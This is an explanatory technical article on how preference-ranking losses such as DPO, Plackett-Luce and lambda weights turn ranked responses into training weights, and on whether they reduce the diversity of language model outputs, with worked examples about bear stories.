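# Ranking-Weighted Training on Preference Data and the Loss of Diversity in Model Outputs

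## How are models trained on ranked responses, and what is output diversity?

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It generates a response by randomly drawing one token after another according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, mostly from the internet, and then train it further to make it useful. Much of this later training relies on people or another model ranking several responses to the same prompt.

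Ranking-weighted training is a general name for methods that convert this order into ranking weights, numbers that set how strongly training imitates or suppresses each response. Training on rankings makes models more useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that OpenAI's labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. But models trained this way also have a reputation for producing similar outputs. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* cites the complaint that ChatGPT cannot produce more than a handful of jokes. This anecdote does not settle how far the ranking weights are responsible, which depends on the details of the training and on how diversity is defined.

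### One prompt, several responses

Ouyang and colleagues include a sample prompt requesting a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For this prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over all possible responses. Most of the probability is spread over an enormous number of stories about a bear and a seal, and a small share is on unrelated responses, such as a recipe for fish soup.

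Developers sample several responses from the policy and have them judged. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this approach to language models, describes showing people four responses and asking for the best one. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a full ranking of between four and nine. Developers use lists mostly to save time, because a labeller who has already read the prompt can judge several answers to it. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

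These rankings are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on which response was better about 73% of the time. A top-ranked story is therefore the one that one person liked best, and another person might well have picked the story ranked second.

Human judgement is also slow, so developers usually train a reward model, a separate model that learns from human (or AI) comparisons to score any response. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, which is not far below the rate at which people agree with one another. Ranking responses with a reward model takes almost no time or money. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) drew eight responses per prompt, used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to compare every pair, and scored each response by its average chance of beating the others.

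Training then changes the policy to make highly ranked stories more probable, poorly ranked ones less probable, or both. Because probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of one story lowers the probability of others, including stories that nobody sampled or judged. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has moved.

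### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of further training. Developers collect examples of good responses and raise the probability of each one, token by token. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts, with demonstrations by their labellers. This method does not directly lower the probability of any response, and it does not require a ranking. Developers can still use a ranking to choose the examples, by drawing N responses and training only on the one ranked first (best-of-N). Best-of-N also works without any training, as a way to select a response when the model is used. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used it that way, with N = 16, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

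Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally starts from a fine-tuned model and adds two stages. The first fits the reward model, and for this developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, since each response turns up in several pairs, and they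 solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts probability towards responses with higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

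A case with two outcomes shows how the divergence works. Suppose the bear story can end in only two ways, with the seal coming along or staying behind, and the reference model gives each ending a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. For each ending, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and weight it by the policy's probability:

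0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and a policy that always brings the seal along has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the reference model's distribution first, the divergence is 0.511 nats for the move to 0.9 and 0.1, and infinite for the complete loss of one ending.

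*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, so a policy that produces other kinds of responses may get high scores for bad text. The penalty is also supposed to maintain diversity and stop the policy from collapsing to single high-reward answers.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. For any scoring function, the trade-off between reward and KL penalty has an exact best solution: multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the total is one. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for r. The score of a response becomes β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability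 under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] ),

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the preferred story and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.626. For the formula to give the preference a 90% probability, the odds between the two stories would have to shift by a factor of nine to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a shift this large, because the probability of a story is the product of hundreds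 of token probabilities. Still, the example shows how hard the loss can pull on a single pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that the pull is stronger the more wrongly the policy's implicit scores order the pair, and that it weakens as the order is corrected.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *TokenRatio* that DPO has become a standard baseline. DPO handles pairs of responses. For longer rankings, researchers either break the list into pairs or replace Bradley-Terry with a model for whole lists, such as Plackett-Luce.

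### What counts as diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ from one another. Kirk and colleagues measure it by drawing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, computing a diversity score for each set of 16, and averaging the 500 scores. They call this average per-input diversity. They also measure across-input diversity by pooling one response from each prompt and computing the diversity score of the pool. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but different answers to different prompts, has no per-input diversity but can have high across-input diversity. A model that opens every story the same way, whatever the prompt, loses some of both.

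Diversity of whole responses also differs from uncertainty about the next token, a distinction that *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* makes. A policy may have many likely options for each word and still produce the same story each time.

Responses can differ in wording, meaning or viewpoint. Two bear stories may share a plot without sharing a sentence, while changing "stayed" to "left" may alter a story's ending and little else. Viewpoint is the hardest to measure. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, distinguish distributional diversity, the statistical spread of a set of texts, from representational diversity, the presence of different perspectives. Sixteen answers to a contested political question could vary widely in vocabulary and argument but all take the same side.

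Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, use a further division that comes from work outside language processing. They divide diversity into variety (how many kinds of item there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread among the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). For the bear stories, these would be the number of plots, how often each plot appears, and how different the plots are.

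### The main measures

Distinct n-grams measures variety in wording. It is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in the pooled responses, divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts reuse more words, which lowers the ratio, so Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both use an adjusted version. It divides instead by the number of different n-grams expected if tokens were drawn at random from the vocabulary, and averages over n-gram lengths from one to five.

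To measure diversity of meaning, researchers run each response through another neural network that outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two responses is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The mean distance over all pairs is near zero when the responses mean much the same thing and near one when they have little in common.

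The Vendi score uses the same similarities. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapted it from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. The calculation puts the similarities between n responses into an n-by-n table, divides each entry by n, finds the table's eigenvalues (which add up to one), computes their Shannon entropy and takes the exponential. The result runs from 1, when all responses are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. A score of 3 means the sample is as diverse as three completely dissimilar responses.

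Take 16 bear stories that use two plots. Stories with the same plot are identical, and stories with different plots are wholly dissimilar, with a similarity of zero. If the split is eight and eight, 64 of the 120 possible pairs have different plots, so the mean distance is 64/120, or 0.53. The nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the two plots, 0.5 and 0.5, and the Vendi score is exactly 2. If twelve stories use one plot and four the other, 48 pairs differ, the mean distance is 0.40, and the eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 give a Vendi score of about 1.75. Other arrangements follow by the same arithmetic:

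| How the 16 stories fall | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Two plots, 12 and 4 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| Two plots, 8 and 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Two plots, 8 and 8, plots half similar | 0.27 | 1.75 |
| Four plots, 4 each | 0.80 | 4 |
| Eight plots, 2 each | 0.93 | 8 |
| Sixteen plots | 1 | 16 |

The lower rows support Friedman and Dieng's criticism that mean distance becomes less sensitive as diversity rises. Going from four plots to sixteen quadruples the Vendi score but raises the mean distance only from 0.80 to 1. But an uneven split between two unrelated plots and an even split between two half-similar plots both have a Vendi score of 1.75, so a researcher can't tell from a fall in the score whether one plot became rarer or the plots became more similar.

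Problems with checkable answers allow another approach. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, one draws n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 attempts, four of them correct, pass@4 comes to 0.73. A more obvious calculation, one minus 0.75 to the fourth power, gives 0.68, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the estimator, shows that this shortcut comes out too low on a consistent basis. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the formula assumes independent draws for the same prompt, and that it loses its meaning when someone counts the test cases of a single program as if they were separate attempts.

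The way pass@k grows with k can indicate how diverse a model's outputs are. A model that always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that has an even chance of solving each problem on every attempt. With sixteen attempts, the first model is still at 50%, while the second is above 99.9%. Researchers studying mathematical reasoning therefore often treat a fall in pass@k, at k above one, as a loss of diversity, as *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes. That paper also counts the different answers a model reaches. This measures diversity more directly than pass@k, which is perfect even for a model with no diversity if it gives the same correct solution every time.

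### Where the measures mislead

Measures of wording and of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues followed an open model family, Olmo 3, through its later training and measured 16 responses to each of 500 creative-writing prompts. In the version trained to reason before answering, the distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They interpret this as the trained model using varied phrasing for semantically identical content. Part of the rise may instead reflect less repetition within each story, since the n-gram score pools all 16 texts and models without later training are prone to repeating themselves. Either way, someone who looked only at the wording would have concluded that training had made the stories more diverse.

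Text length can also distort diversity scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares news summaries by six models and finds that every score based on the ratio of different words to total words correlates strongly with length. The model with the longest summaries scored as the least diverse, probably for that reason. Self-BLEU, which treats one response as a reference text and measures how much the others overlap with it, correlated only weakly with length. The paper recommends reporting length alongside every score and warns that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. Cutting all texts to the length of the shortest removes the problem, but adding a new model then means recalculating the scores for all the old ones.

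Diversity measures based on embeddings depend on which embedding model is used. Su and colleagues tested 21 of these measures on sets of 10,000 items in which they varied variety, balance or disparity one at a time, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did roughly half as well on real sentences as on simulated data, and they advise against using it. It also detected balance poorly with one embedding model and well with another. An entropy measure computed on a graph of the embeddings did best overall, with the Vendi score next among their general recommendations. No measure responded to only one of the three components. The real sentences came from large collections of Wikipedia text, so the ranking of measures may not hold for a small set such as 16 stories about a bear, though the dependence on the embedding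 model very likely does.

Diversity scores also depend on sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues sampled responses at temperature 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. The two studies' scores are therefore not directly comparable.

Finally, some diversity consists of mistakes. A model that gets arithmetic wrong in many different ways looks diverse, and training that removes the errors will lower its diversity score. When answers can be checked, Karouzos and colleagues compute diversity once over all responses and once over only the correct ones, because only a fall in the second figure counts as real narrowing.

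### Why diversity matters

A good model should answer a question with one right answer the same way every time, but many requests have more than one good answer. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers classify. Someone who asks for ten ideas wants ten different ones, and a teacher whose students all ask for a bear story would want the stories to differ. Kirk and colleagues mention scientific research and red teaming as other uses that need varied outputs. In red teaming, a model writes attacks to find another model's weaknesses, and repeating the same attack reveals no new weaknesses.

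Diversity also matters for hard problems, though less obviously. A common way to get better results from a model is to let it try many times and keep an attempt that passes a test or a proof checker. Where no checker exists, one can take the most frequent answer. Both methods depend on differences between attempts. If sixteen attempts are near-copies of one solution, they succeed or fail together, and a majority vote among them is no more informative than a single answer.

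A model that answers millions of questions on which people reasonably disagree can favour one perspective without any single answer looking unreasonable, since the slant appears only across many responses. Preference training is relevant here because the rankings reflect the views of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. Karouzos and colleagues point out that diversity scores can show that a model's answers have narrowed without showing which perspectives have been lost.

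## How is a ranking turned into training weights?

Suppose the policy has written four stories about the bear and the seal, and a reward model has scored them 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so two are good, one is mediocre and one is bad. Developers need a formula that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each story. Many of the available formulas come from learning to rank, the branch of machine learning used to order search results, and they assign quite different weights to these four stories.

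Most of these schemes use the score that DPO assigns to a response, s = β log(π/π_ref). The loss is a function of four scores, s₁ to s₄, numbered from the best story to the worst. The slope of the loss with respect to a score gives the push on that story, which is the direction and strength with which a small training step moves its score. All four scores are zero at the start of training, so it is natural to compare the schemes at equal scores, although the pushes change as the scores separate.

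### Imitating the top response

Reward-ranked fine-tuning applies best-of-N to training by having the policy imitate only the response that the reward model ranks first. The loss is −log π(y₁), where y₁ is the top-ranked story, so the ranking weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The stories labelled 0.9 and 0.1 both get zero weight, despite the difference in their labels.

De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, use a gentler version. They store N recent attempts at a task, repeatedly draw a random batch of m attempts, and imitate the best few in each batch. If they keep only one winner per batch, the share of the training weight that falls on the attempt ranked r-th is

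share(r) = C(N − r, m − 1) / C(N, m).

For the four stories, batches of two give shares of 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. Batches of three give 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and a batch of all four gives 1, 0, 0 and 0 again. Larger batches therefore put more of the weight on the top-ranked stories. De Vries and colleagues wanted cautious updates because their scores were noisy. They designed the method for agents that act in live systems, where it is often impractical to restart from the same state and collect several attempts at one task. The stored attempts therefore don't need to share a prompt. On a box-pushing puzzle and a search task, the method matched PPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that a later section covers. Both tests measure task success, so they give no direct evidence about diversity.

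### Comparing pairs

Developers can apply the DPO loss to all six pairs in a list of four responses:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), summed over every pair in which i ranks above j.

When two stories have equal scores, their pair pushes the winner up by 0.5 and the loser down by 0.5. The top story wins three comparisons, the second wins two and loses one, and so on. If all four scores are equal, the pushes on ranks 1 to 4 therefore total 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so training pushes the worst story down as hard as it pushes the best one up.

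Many developers use fewer pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest. With four responses, the pushes are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Another option is to compare the best response with each of the others. Averaged over the three pairs, the pushes are 0.5, −0.17, −0.17 and −0.17, so training pushes the story labelled 0.9 down as hard as the one labelled 0.1.

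Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) compared these options in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*. Using a varied set of losing responses worked better than using only the worst one. Using all pairs was not significantly better than comparing the best response with each of the others, so the ordering among the lower ranks seems to have added little to quality in their tests.

### The Plackett-Luce loss

Pairs break up the list. The Plackett-Luce model instead gives a probability to the whole ranking, by imagining that someone picks the best story from all four, then the best of the remaining three, and then the better of the last two. At each stage the chance of picking a story is proportional to exp(s). The loss is the negative logarithm of the product:

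loss = −Σᵢ log( exp(sᵢ) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(sⱼ) ).

If all four responses have equal scores, the probability of the observed ranking is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/24, and the loss is ln 24, about 3.18. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues derive this list version of DPO in an appendix, where the term that depends only on the prompt cancels at every stage, as it does for pairs. Liu and colleagues show that an earlier method, preference ranking optimization (PRO), uses the same loss.

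The push on a story has two parts. The story gains 1 from the stage at which it is picked. It also loses its current chance of being picked at that stage and at every earlier one. With equal scores this gives:

- rank 1: 1 − 1/4 = 0.75
- rank 2: 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = 0.42
- rank 3: 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.08
- rank 4: 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 − 1 = −1.08

Although the loss begins by picking the winner, at equal scores its largest push by far is the downward one on the worst story, and the second story gets more than half as much upward push as the first. The pattern is stronger in longer lists. With eight responses, the top one gets a push of 0.88 and the bottom one gets −1.72.

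The pushes change during training. Once the fourth story has a very low score, it drops out of the calculation, and the pushes on the other three become 0.67, 0.17 and −0.83. Once the third story's score is also very low, the pushes on the first two are 0.5 and −0.5, so training now pushes down the story labelled 0.9. The loss reaches zero only when the gaps between the scores are infinite. With enough training, a Plackett-Luce loss that at first suppresses bad responses can therefore end up separating good ones.

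### What ranks leave out

The Plackett-Luce loss and the equally weighted pairs depend only on the order of the labels. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of three responses, labelled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first contains an excellent response, a middling one and a terrible one, while the responses in the second are nearly interchangeable. A pure ranking loss produces the same pushes for both lists. It also requires an order even when two responses are tied. In the list of four stories, the gap between 1.0 and 0.9 counts as much as the gap between 0.5 and 0.1. This matters for diversity because the policy may learn to avoid a story that is nearly as good as the best.

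A softmax loss keeps this information. It first turns the labels into target shares pᵢ that add up to one, and then fits the policy's scores to them:

loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log( exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ).

The push on a story is its target share minus its current share. Liu and colleagues test a version in which the targets are proportional to the labels. For the four stories, the targets are 0.40, 0.36, 0.20 and 0.04, and the pushes at equal scores are 0.15, 0.11, −0.05 and −0.21. The two good stories get similar pushes. With this loss, the pushes are zero when the shares match the targets, whereas the losses based on order alone keep widening the gaps.

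*Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a common variant, InfoNCA, in which the targets are proportional to exp(label/τ). Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the targets on the responses with the highest labels. At τ = 1 the targets are 0.34, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.14. At τ = 0.1 they are 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 and nearly zero, and the second story's push is only 0.02. Using the labels therefore doesn't guarantee that good responses are treated evenly, because a low temperature can magnify a small difference between their labels.

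### Lambda weights

LiPO's preferred loss, LiPO-λ, returns to pairs but weights them unequally. The weights derive from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality. A search engine should put the most relevant pages first, and mistakes near the top of the page matter most because that is where people look. DCG gives each item a gain that depends on its label, divides the gain by a discount that depends on its position, and adds up the results:

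DCG = Σ gain / discount, with gain = 2^label − 1 and discount = log₂(1 + rank).

The gains of the four stories are 1, 0.87, 0.41 and 0.07, and the discounts for the four positions are 1, 1.58, 2 and 2.32. In the correct order the DCG is 1.78. Swapping the two best stories lowers it only to 1.74, but swapping the best and the worst lowers it to 1.26.

The lambda weight of a pair is the size of this change. It multiplies the difference in gain by the difference in the inverse discounts:

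Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| × |1/Dᵢ − 1/Dⱼ|,

and the loss is the all-pairs loss with each term multiplied by Δᵢⱼ. If the policy's scores put the stories in the same order as the labels, the three pairs that contain the top story carry about 78% of the total weight. Under equal weighting they carry 50%. Most of the 78% comes from one pair, the best story against the worst, which has 47% of the total on its own. The best story against the second best has only 4%, compared with 17% under equal weighting. Lambda weights are thus top-heavy and at the same time fairly indifferent to which of two good stories comes first.

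They also depend on margins. In the two lists of three labels above, the pair of first and last responses has about 50 times as much weight when the labels are widely spaced as when they are close together.

LiPO takes the ranks in the discount from the policy's current scores and recomputes them during training. If the policy ranked the four stories in reverse order, the pairs with the best story would carry only 53% of the weight, and the pairs with the worst story would carry 85%. The weight concentrates on pairs with whichever response the policy currently ranks first. When that response is bad, the main effect is to lower its score.

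Other weights from the same family behave differently. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, use lambda-type weights to transfer preferences from English to other languages. They rank four responses to each prompt, a good and a bad one in English and a good and a bad one in the target language. Their main scheme, nDCG2, replaces the positions in the formula with the distance between two positions, so neighbours in the ranking get the largest discount factor. Under this scheme, when the bear stories are in the correct order, the pairs with the top story carry only 32% of the weight, less than under equal weighting, and the second story gets a slightly stronger upward push than the first. *Language Chain in Alignment* reports win rates, multiple-choice accuracy and reward, but doesn't measure diversity.

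### Optimising NDCG directly

Normalised DCG, or NDCG, is DCG divided by its highest possible value, so it is at most 1. Lambda weights use changes in DCG only to weight pairs. Some researchers would rather maximise NDCG itself, but gradient training needs a slope, and NDCG doesn't provide a useful one. A small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, so NDCG stays flat until two responses swap places, and then it jumps.

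Zhao and colleagues replace the exact sort with an approximate one, in which each response occupies each position with some probability. They also describe a simpler substitute, ApproxNDCG, which estimates the rank of a response as 1 plus a smooth count of the responses that score higher. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) passes the scores through a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours, and makes each swap partial. It also replaces the DPO score with the average log-probability per token, plus a term that depends on the rank, because a response can have a high DPO score while its probability remains low.

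These losses concentrate on the top less than the name suggests, at least at first. When all scores are equal, ApproxNDCG estimates the same rank for every response and so gives each the same discount. The push on each response is then proportional to its gain minus the average gain, which for the four stories gives 0.41, 0.28, −0.17 and −0.52. The discount starts to favour the top only after the policy scores some responses above others. Zhao and colleagues evaluate their method with win rates and chat benchmarks, and their evaluation plan has no diversity score.

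### The schemes side by side

The table gives the pushes on the four stories when their scores are equal. The two lambda schemes need an order to calculate the discounts, so for them the scores differ very slightly and are in the right order. The sizes of the pushes can't be compared between rows, because a change in the learning rate could rescale them, but the values in the last column can.

| Scheme | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 1's share of the upward push |
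|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top response only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Best against worst | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 100% |
| Best against each other response | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 100% |
| Lambda weights (LiPO) | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 84% |
| All pairs | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | 75% |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 | 64% |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.17 | −0.52 | 60% |
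| Softmax, targets proportional to labels | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.21 | 58% |
| Lambda weights by distance (nDCG2) | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.15 | 46% |

Ranking losses differ in how strongly they train a model to imitate the top response. Some put all of the upward push on one response, and others spread it almost evenly over the good ones. Under Plackett-Luce, the worst story alone takes 93% of the downward push. If top-heavy weighting reduces diversity, these losses should reduce it by different amounts. To test this, someone would need to train the same model with several of them and measure the diversity of the outputs.

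### LiPO's experiments

LiPO came close to such a test in 2024, but for quality only. Liu and colleagues trained T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model that is tiny by current standards, on lists of eight responses, and used the same lists for every loss. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering users in a dialogue. A larger language model then judged how often the trained policy's output beat a reference response:

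| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| All pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Lambda weights | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The margins of error are about one percentage point, so lambda weights have a clear lead in dialogue and a slight one in summarisation. Human raters showed a clearer preference in summarisation, choosing the lambda-weighted model's summary as the best of three in 40% of cases, against 19% for all pairs and 16% for Plackett-Luce. In dialogue, they chose the lambda-weighted model's response in 27% of cases and each of the other two in 20%.

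The softmax loss did badly, even though it uses the labels. Liu and colleagues explain that it suits lists in which most labels are zero, such as records of which search result someone clicked, whereas most responses from a decent policy are plausible. The poor result suggests that spreading the weight evenly over good responses may reduce quality, though this is not the only difference between the softmax loss and the other losses.

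Most losses improved when the list grew beyond two responses, but only the lambda-weighted loss kept improving robustly as it grew further. The full lambda weight worked better than versions that kept only the gain difference or only the discount difference. In a test with human rankings of three responses but no labels, the labels were computed from the ranks, which makes them evenly spaced. Lambda weights still had the highest win rate, at 27.1% against 25.5% for all pairs and 23.5% for Plackett-Luce, so their advantage cannot come entirely from information about the margins.

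The main text of LiPO contains no measure of diversity. All its results come from a judge comparing single responses from different models, so a policy that had collapsed to one excellent summary per post could score very well.

### Ranked choices, robust lists and f-RPO

Tang and Feng start from the way people give feedback. An annotator who sees five responses may be able to name the best one or two without being able to order the rest. Their framework, ranked choice preference optimization, takes a statistical model of such choices and turns it into a loss. One choice model is the first stage, or the first few stages, of Plackett-Luce. The other, called Mallows-RMJ, assumes that the chance of picking a response falls by a constant factor φ with each step down the true ranking, however large or small the differences in quality are. If the annotator names the best two of four stories, the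 (smoothed) loss is

loss = −log φ × [ 3σ(s₂ − s₁) + σ(s₃ − s₂) + σ(s₄ − s₂) ].

The factor of 3 is the size of the list minus the rank, so comparisons nearer the top count for more. When the scores are equal, the pushes are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, leaving out the factor −log φ. The second story is pushed down as hard as the worst, even though the annotator named it as one of the best two. The pushes are the same if the annotator names only the best story or ranks all four, so the type of feedback matters only once the scores have separated. Under the Mallows-RMJ loss, a pair has the most influence when its scores are close and little when the policy scores it in the wrong order by a wide margin. The DPO loss pulls hardest on those badly wrong pairs, so the Mallows-RMJ loss is less sensitive to labelling errors.

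Tang and Feng trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of five responses. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Mallows-RMJ loss on the best two responses raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, to 53.0%, compared with 40.2% for DPO. But judges tend to favour long answers, and after the benchmark's correction for length the win rates were 42.0% and 41.2%, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. Training on the best one, two, three or four responses gave win rates of 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the advantage of using the best two could be noise. The main text reports win rates and training times but no diversity scores.

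In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how errors in the ranking affect training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the Plackett-Luce loss on deliberately corrupted rankings of four responses, then measured how well its ordering of new responses agreed with the correct one, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). With clean rankings, the agreement was 0.36. Swapping the two most similar neighbours in every training list reduced it to 0.32, but moving a lower-ranked response to first place in every list reduced it to 0.10.

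The four stories show why. Swapping the two good ones changes each of their pushes by 0.33, whereas moving the bad one to the top changes its push from −1.08 to 0.75. To limit the damage, Wu and colleagues mix the usual loss with a small share of the loss for the worst possible ranking, which is the reverse of the policy's current order. A 5% share modestly raised agreement under the severe corruption, from 0.10 to 0.15. The extra term penalises large gaps between scores, which might also protect diversity, but the main text includes no test of this. Without the correction, moving from two responses to four brought no consistent improvement when a reward model ranked fresh responses during training.

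Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, let developers set the rank weights by hand. Their method, f-RPO, gives each rank one weight as a winner and another as a loser. By default, the winner weight is proportional to the number of responses below it, which for the four stories means 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. Each winner then distributes its weight over the responses below it in proportion to their distance in rank, so the loser weights add up to 0, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.64. In one of the two most successful versions, the loss is

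loss = ½ Σᵢ (loserᵢ − winnerᵢ) × σ(sᵢ).

At the start of training, the pushes are proportional to 0.50, 0.25, −0.11 and −0.64. The top story gets 67% of the upward push, close to its share under Plackett-Luce. Unlike Plackett-Luce, this loss has bounded terms, and the push on a response fades as its score moves far from zero in either direction.

Haldar and colleagues trained base models that had no earlier instruction training and compared each trained model with its starting point. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this version of f-RPO won 81% of comparisons, against 59% for Mallows-RMJ and 57% for Plackett-Luce. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were much closer, at 55%, 51% and 49%. The researchers kept only lists in which neighbouring responses had clearly different reward scores, which removes the near-ties that make pure ranking losses questionable. In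 the main text, they report ranking accuracy and win rates but no measure of diversity.

These experiments leave open whether the most top-heavy loss gives the best responses. Mallows-RMJ, which initially pushes up only the top response, did best in Tang and Feng's tests but did worse than the more evenly weighted f-RPO in those of Haldar and colleagues. Each method won in the paper that introduced it, and the papers used different models and data, so it is too early to rank the methods.

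### Ranked training of image models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Calculating the exact probability that such a model gives to an image is infeasible, so researchers usually replace the DPO score with a measure of how much better the policy removes noise from the image than the reference model does. With this replacement, the list losses also apply to diffusion models. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Plackett-Luce loss to ranked images. Its abstract reports better visual quality and preference alignment than pairwise DPO but does not mention diversity. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) introduces Diffusion LAIR, a list loss that uses the reward scores of the images as well as their order.

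Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, adapted lambda weights in a method called RankDPO. They generated images for 58,000 prompts with four different models and labelled each image with the share of comparisons it won according to five reward models. RankDPO takes the ranks in the discount from these labels, whereas LiPO takes them from the policy. With labels like those of the four stories, the pairs containing the top image would carry 78% of the weight however the policy ranked the images during training.

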